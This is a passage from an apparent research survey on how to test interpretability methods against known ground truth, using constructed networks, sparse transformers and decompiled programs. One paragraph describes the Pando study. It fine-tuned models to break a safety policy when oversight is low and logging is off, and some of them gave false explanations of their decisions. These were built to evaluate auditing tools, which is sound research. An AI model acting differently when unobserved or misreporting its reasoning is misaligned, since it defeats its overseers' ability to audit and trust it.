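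### Whether the units mean what their names say

Madsen and colleagues had people assess how interpretable the library's concepts are. Such a study can show that people understand a concept. Showing that the corresponding direction in the model represents that concept would require testing when the direction is active and how it affects the output.

They do report that larger models predict the concept annotations more accurately and make more of their predictions through the concepts. This is good evidence that the training attaches names to directions. A direction could still represent more than its name describes, because the model also uses it to predict text. For instance, if texts about loud sounds often mention emergencies, a direction trained on "loud sounds" could also respond to quiet emergencies because doing so helps predict the next token.

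A test with reworded texts could detect this. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* looked at features that fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence but did not fire on another version. The sentence contained the concept in the feature's label in only 58% of cases, and in the rest the feature had fired without it. Those labels were written after training, so the natural conclusion is that the labels in these cases were incomplete. In Steerling-8B, where the names came before training, the same result would mean that training had not made the direction match its name exactly.

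The annotations apply to whole chunks of text, so they don't establish which token should activate the direction. For example, the labels "the word 'loud'" and "passages about loud sounds" could both fit the same annotated chunks.

### How independent the names are

A language model presumably wrote the tags, since people could not have written hundreds of millions of them. The resulting names are still independent in one useful sense, because they existed before the model being labelled was trained, and anyone testing a labelling method on that model can withhold them. They are less independent of how language models generally describe text. If the labelling method uses a language model similar to the one that wrote the tags, both may choose the same wording or make the same mistake, and the match would still count as a success.

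The annotator's errors are a more serious problem, because they become part of the training. For example, if the annotator marks every text with the word "explosion" as being about loud sounds, even when the text is about population growth, training would make the direction respond to those texts too. Its name would then be wrong even though it matched the annotations perfectly.

Checking a sample would reduce both problems. People could describe a few hundred concepts from example texts, without seeing the names, and then decide whether each concept is present in new texts that the annotator has not processed. If the direction's activity matched their decisions, a tester would have reference labels that don't depend on a language model's judgement.

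### Planting one concept and asking for its label

A more direct test would be to write a description of a single concept, train an ordinary language model so that a chosen direction follows that description, and then check whether a labelling method reports the description from the direction. The transfer of Tracr programs into GPT-2 comes close, but its variables are things like letter counts, and its developers did not use them to test labels. In late 2025, Feldhus and Kopf were still calling for a benchmark with agreed descriptions, so no test of this kind seems to have become standard.

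People could supply the words for such a test. Feldhus and Kopf list datasets in which human annotators have marked concepts in, for example, beer and hotel reviews. Using these annotations would avoid the doubts about names written by a language model, but it would restrict the test to a small vocabulary of obvious concepts. A method that can label "complains about the service" might still fail on a feature for which nobody has thought of a category.

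Before running the labelling method, the experimenter would also have to use texts labelled by people to check that the direction follows the description. Otherwise a mismatch would be as ambiguous as an SAE's failure on an InterpBench-style model, which may result from the training.

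## Whether results on constructed networks carry over to ordinary trained ones

A benchmark such as REBench hides the answers by stripping the names out of its test programs, which leaves the machine code unchanged. The test programs also come from the same compilers as the programs analysts study. Open-source programs may differ from malware or private firmware, but a tester can reduce that problem by choosing different programs.

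Building known answers into a network makes it different from ordinary trained ones. Tracr calculates weights that ordinary training would be very unlikely to produce, strict interchange training pushes unused components towards having no effect, and SynthSAEBench doesn't involve a network at all. Choosing different examples doesn't help much, because every Tracr model has the same unusual kind of weights.

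Madsen and colleagues give a reason to expect constructed and ordinary networks to differ greatly. Ordinary training rewards a language model for predicting text, not for forming representations that divide into meaningful units. A method could therefore do well on planted features and fail on an ordinary network that has no comparable features. However, Madsen and colleagues are arguing for their own alternative, Steerling-8B, and training can produce structure that it doesn't explicitly reward, so whether ordinary networks have such features needs to be tested.

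### What would count as realism

One test of realism is whether a constructed network's weights and activations resemble those of ordinary networks. InterpBench's roughly resemble those of networks trained on the same small tasks. Another test is whether methods fail on the constructed network in familiar ways, as SAEs do on SynthSAEBench. For someone choosing a method, the most important test is whether methods rank in the same order on constructed and ordinary networks. A network with odd weights would still be useful if the method that did best on it also did best on language models.

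The ranking is also the hardest thing to check, because finding the correct ranking on a language model would require ground truth, which is missing. Researchers have to use a substitute, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.

The circuit results from Mueller and colleagues allow a rough comparison between a known circuit and two ordinary models, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-2 Small. The methods other than exact patching rank in the same order on all three, except that the two versions of EAP tie on GPT-2 Small. Exact patching ranks last on the known circuit, third on Qwen and first on GPT-2 Small. Because its rank differs between the two ordinary models, its rank on a single test network could not match both.

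Small ordinary models may also be unrepresentative. GPT-2 Small, one of the most studied models, gets 92% of Mueller and colleagues' indirect object questions right but only 6% of their simple multiple-choice questions. The researchers warn that it may work in a qualitatively different way from larger models.

The results for SAEs give less reason to expect synthetic tests to carry over. On SynthSAEBench, SAEs learn directions close to many of the planted ones. Single dimensions of the activations could not match this, because the planted directions are random. But in ordinary language models, Mueller and colleagues found that SAE features were no better than single dimensions at locating the variables of a task. The best method was distributed alignment search, which uses examples to learn where a given variable is stored.

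### Simple networks as a minimum bar

Lindner and colleagues treated success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a method. On this view, a constructed network doesn't have to be realistic, as long as it is easier to interpret than a language model. It contains the structure the method is supposed to find and little else. If the method can't find that structure there, it will probably fail in a larger network, where many other computations run at the same time.

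In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to a much more natural kind of model. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields, using a rule that depends on one to four of those fields. For example, a model might break a safety policy when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Some models learned to explain their decisions correctly, some learned to give a false explanation that cites other fields, and some learned no explanation. A language model agent then saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of an interpretability tool, and had to predict 90 others.

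When the models explained themselves correctly, asking them for an explanation worked at least as well as using any tool. When the explanations were false or missing, gradient-based tools raised the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, but SAEs did not reliably help. The SAE tool listed the most relevant features with their automatically written labels, so the experiment also tested whether such labels are useful. Zhong and colleagues found that many of the unhelpful tools mainly showed which fields and values were in the input, and little about which fields determined the decision. They conclude that methods that struggle in such a favourable setting are unlikely to succeed in a real audit.

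But the test may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage. They came from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Google's own Gemma 2 models, before Zhong and colleagues planted any rules. They therefore could not have learned features for those rules, and SAEs trained on the fine-tuned models might have done better.

Even a simple network can lack something a method needs, such as meaningful text for a labelling method or large enough gradients for EAP. A failure for either reason would be poor evidence about how the method performs on a language model.

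Such a failure can be hard to recognise. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six ways in which common measurements go wrong while still returning a plausible number. In one case, the calculation overstated an attention head's contribution by up to three times because the model applied normalisation in a different order than the calculation assumed. In another, swapping activations gave erratic results because the measured outcome was already at its maximum. These examples come from ordinary language models in a single research programme, and each fault appeared in only one or two of the four models studied. A constructed network trained until it is almost perfectly confident could also have the second problem.

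The minimum-bar argument is therefore convincing only when the tester knows why a method failed and has reason to think ordinary networks share the cause. A good test case would be a network that satisfies the method's assumptions exactly, so that a failure would be hard to blame on the choice of network.

### The Sparse Transformer

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, describe a network that comes close to this for SAEs and also processes natural language. The paper, from October 2026, presents a five-layer transformer trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but at each token the network keeps only the K most active and sets the others to zero. In the main model K is 8, so the layer's output is a sum of eight vectors:

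MLP output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₈v₈

Each a is a neuron's activation, and each v is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. The MLP layers of ordinary transformers also add up one vector per neuron, but far more of their neurons contribute at once. Limiting the sum to eight neurons forces neurons to specialise, and it makes the output the kind of short sum that an SAE is designed to recover.

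Korznikov and colleagues fixed how many neurons could be active, but training determined what each neuron responded to. To measure how easy the neurons were to label, they picked 100 at random and gave GPT-4o-mini the texts that activated each one most. GPT-4o-mini wrote a label for each neuron, then used it to sort 20 other texts, half of which activated the neuron.

| Network | Neurons per layer | Labelling score |
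|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 |

Guessing would score 0.5. The dense network with equal loss predicts text as well as the Sparse Transformer, but its neurons are much harder to label. The low score at equal width indicates that most of the gain comes from sparsity rather than the larger number of neurons.

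Korznikov and colleagues then tested whether an SAE and a transcoder could recover the vectors v in the middle layer. The SAE was trained on the layer's output, while the transcoder, which has a similar design, learned to predict that output from the layer's input. Both had 8,192 latents with eight active at a time, to match the layer. For each true vector, the researchers measured the cosine similarity with the closest learned direction. The average was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. Random directions would score about 0.24.

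The SAE's result illustrates the minimum-bar argument. The SAE had the right number of latents and could have learned the correct vectors, but its average similarity stayed below 0.47 in all five configurations that Korznikov and colleagues tried. It seems to have the same problem as the SAEs that reconstructed synthetic activations with the wrong features.

The transcoder's lead is less certain to carry over, because a transcoder is built much like one of the Sparse Transformer's own MLP layers. Korznikov and colleagues point out that the lead persisted when they changed the number of active latents or the rule for choosing them. But even then, the transcoder resembled the Sparse Transformer's layers more than it would resemble an ordinary dense layer. The ranking has some support from a 2025 paper they cite, in which Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose reported that transcoders beat SAEs for interpretability.

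### Polysemantic neurons with known ingredients

The Sparse Transformer's neurons are easier to label than those of ordinary models, which limits its value as a test of labelling methods. Korznikov and colleagues made a harder test by training a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the 8,192 sparse neurons in the model's middle layer (distillation).

They measured how active each dense neuron was, on average, when a given sparse neuron fired, and vice versa. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with a typical sparse neuron. In the other direction, it took about 150 sparse neurons to account for 80% of the activity associated with one dense neuron. For example, the four sparse neurons with the most influence on one dense neuron promote:

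- names of body parts after "own"
- verbs after "they"
- "again" or "in" after "together"
- expressions of time after "upon"

A tester could check whether a labelling method reports all four or only the one that produces the strongest activations. MAIA's artificial "either/or" neurons allow a similar test, but here the mixture arose through training. However, the dense layer learned by copying a sparse one, and it is only a hypothesis that neurons in ordinary language models become polysemantic in a similar way.

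The ingredients would also need reliable names. Korznikov and colleagues based their claim that the neurons have clear meanings partly on GPT-4o-mini's labels. If a tester used those labels as the correct answers for another labelling method, the score would measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini. The original labelling test could also miss labels that are somewhat too broad, because it includes only ten inactive texts per neuron.

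Korznikov and colleagues also described 20 neurons by hand. These descriptions are more independent, but they don't settle the difficult cases. One neuron in the last layer is described as "loud sounds", and it activates most strongly on phrases such as "loud noise" and "loud bang". Those phrases would also fit the description "the word 'loud'", the same ambiguity as in the GPT-2 feature on Neuronpedia. Another description, which gives the neuron's trigger as the colon or dash after a phrase such as "something strange", is too narrow, because the neuron also fires at about half its maximum strength on the word "a" that follows the dash.

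The network is also very different from a modern language model. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that its neurons mostly represent surface patterns, characters' states and simple story conventions. Their results from 35 small models suggest that larger versions may be practical. They estimate that a network with MLP layers about 2.3 times as wide could predict text just as well with 8 active neurons instead of 64.

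### Whether a network has one correct mechanism

Even when the units are known, more than one set of them may explain a result. Given "She brushed her hair and looked in the", the Sparse Transformer predicts "mirror". With all but three MLP neurons switched off, that word keeps 96% of its usual probability. But when Korznikov and colleagues switched off only those three, it kept about 90%, so other neurons must be able to support the same prediction.

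*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" always give the same answer but use different intermediate values.

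Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then listed the logical operations that each neuron in a circuit could be performing, given its activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of more than 45,000. They also started with two algorithms and used interchange interventions to look for them in the network. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match their variables to neurons.

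The median number of interpretations rose from 38 for networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 for networks with five. Networks that learned several logical functions at once had fewer interpretations, though the number did not clearly fall any further after four functions. A language model learns vastly more tasks, which might reduce the ambiguity, but these networks are too small to tell. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to large models, and argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

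Some of the ambiguity arises because the test counted a circuit as correct if it worked alone, even if the parts left out also affected the full network's output. InterpBench's strictness term excludes many such circuits. In an ordinary network, a researcher can only check whether the parts left out have an effect, and they often do.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that interchange interventions can also be too lenient. A network may spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers often learn a map that rewrites the activations in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between two inputs and then reverse the map. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, if the map can be arbitrarily complex, it can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task.

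If the activations still contain enough information to identify the input, and each possible output has some set of activations that produces it, then a sufficiently complex map can compute the algorithm's answer and choose activations that make the network give that answer. The match would result from the map's computation and would not show that the network uses the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues showed this on the indirect object task with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm they tested has one internal variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time. With a complex map, even networks with random weights, which can't do the task, matched the algorithm on 100% of test swaps. With a linear map, only the trained network came close to a perfect match.

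A linear map is thus a more informative test, but only if the network stores its variables linearly. There is evidence that some networks store some concepts in other ways. A control with random weights helps, as it did for Heap and colleagues' labelling scores.

Tracr and InterpBench largely avoid this difficulty because the experimenter decides in advance where each variable belongs. InterpBench also swaps whole components, without a learned map. A planted mechanism is therefore better supported than one found by a flexible search. But it may not be the only correct description of the network, so a tester who rejects every other answer could penalise a correct one.

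Binaries are similarly ambiguous, since different source programs can compile to the same machine code. Debug symbols resolve that ambiguity, but an ordinary network has no equivalent, and it is also unclear which units to label. Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs trained from different random starting points find different features. Each SAE's labels could be accurate for its own features, even if the SAEs divide the same activations differently. Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic response of asking only whether an explanation predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. A tester can apply that standard to a label without first deciding which set of features is correct.

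### Comparing two networks without describing them

It may be possible to tell that two networks work in the same way without knowing what that way is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, from March 2026, presents a method for this. It makes variants of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task. It then compares the activations to see whether each network is more similar to its own variant or to the other network. If both networks work in the same way, each result should be about equally likely. The score is

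congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Each of the n rounds makes two comparisons, one for each network, and s is the number of comparisons in which the network is closer to its own variant. The score is 1 if this happens in half of the comparisons (s = n) and 0 if it happens in all of them (s = 2n).

The researchers first tested the score on constructed networks. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains every number from 1 to 10, then used InterpBench's technique to make 100 networks for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two rely on counting. Pairs of networks that shared an algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

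They then applied the score to ordinary language models doing the indirect object task. It averaged 0.73 among GPT-2 models and 0.92 among Pythia models, but only 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. So a method calibrated on constructed networks gave a sensible result on ordinary ones, although that result was compared with other researchers' interpretations. Two pairs of models from different families also had unexpectedly high scores, which they could not explain.

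A tester could use the same score to test realism directly, by comparing a network trained to follow the published indirect object circuit with GPT-2 Small itself. A low score would suggest that the constructed network does the task differently, even if its weights look natural.

### Decompiling ordinarily trained transformers

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (February 2026) provides evidence that training can produce simple mechanisms that no one built in. The researchers trained small transformers in the ordinary way on tasks such as sorting and copying, then tried to extract a program from each.

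Their method first translates the whole transformer into a variant of RASP. The translation is exact if a linear operation can replace each layer normalisation, but the resulting program is enormous because it includes every path through the network. The method then removes parts that don't affect the output and replaces the remaining operations with simple ones where it can. The researchers counted a program as successful if it matched the network's answers on at least 90% of inputs.

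On the task of finding the most frequent character, a one-layer network became a 56-line program and a four-layer network became a 16,201,616-line program. Simplification reduced both to three lines, which count how often each character occurs and give the highest score to the most common one.

Success depended strongly on whether the network had learned a general solution. The researchers trained on inputs shorter than 50 tokens and tested on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens.

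| Tasks | Worked on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Failed on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

A formal language is a set of strings defined by a rule, such as correctly nested brackets. The method recovered a program for 17 of the 22 tasks with a general solution and for none of the other six. The researchers think the unsuccessful networks rely on heuristics that have no short program. The method itself can also cause a failure, as it did with one of the bracket languages, where a linear operation couldn't replace the layer normalisation.

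These results make Tracr's programs look less artificial, since ordinary training sometimes produces mechanisms of the same kind. They also qualify Madsen and colleagues' argument, because the training objective did not specifically reward short programs. But a benchmark made only of Tracr-like networks would leave out networks that rely on heuristics, and a language model probably contains many heuristics.

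The extracted programs aren't always unique. For copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, the researchers found two programs, one that looks up sequences of three tokens and another that uses only operations that move information between positions. Networks trained from different random starting points could also yield different programs, though these were often similar.

According to the paper, a simple program is unlikely to describe a whole language model but might describe individual abilities. One example is its program for copying strings without repeated tokens, which records the token before each position, finds the place where that record matches the current token, and copies the token there. To copy "d a c", it outputs "a" after "d" because "a" followed "d" in the original. Researchers have found attention heads that do the same thing, called induction heads,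 in real language models.

A recovered program could therefore help test labels on a network that nobody designed. It shows what each variable contains and how later steps use it, but it comes from an interpretability method, so it is not an independent record. Its variables also have names such as `a1` and `new_a1`, which are no more informative than Ghidra's placeholders, so a person would have to write the correct descriptions.
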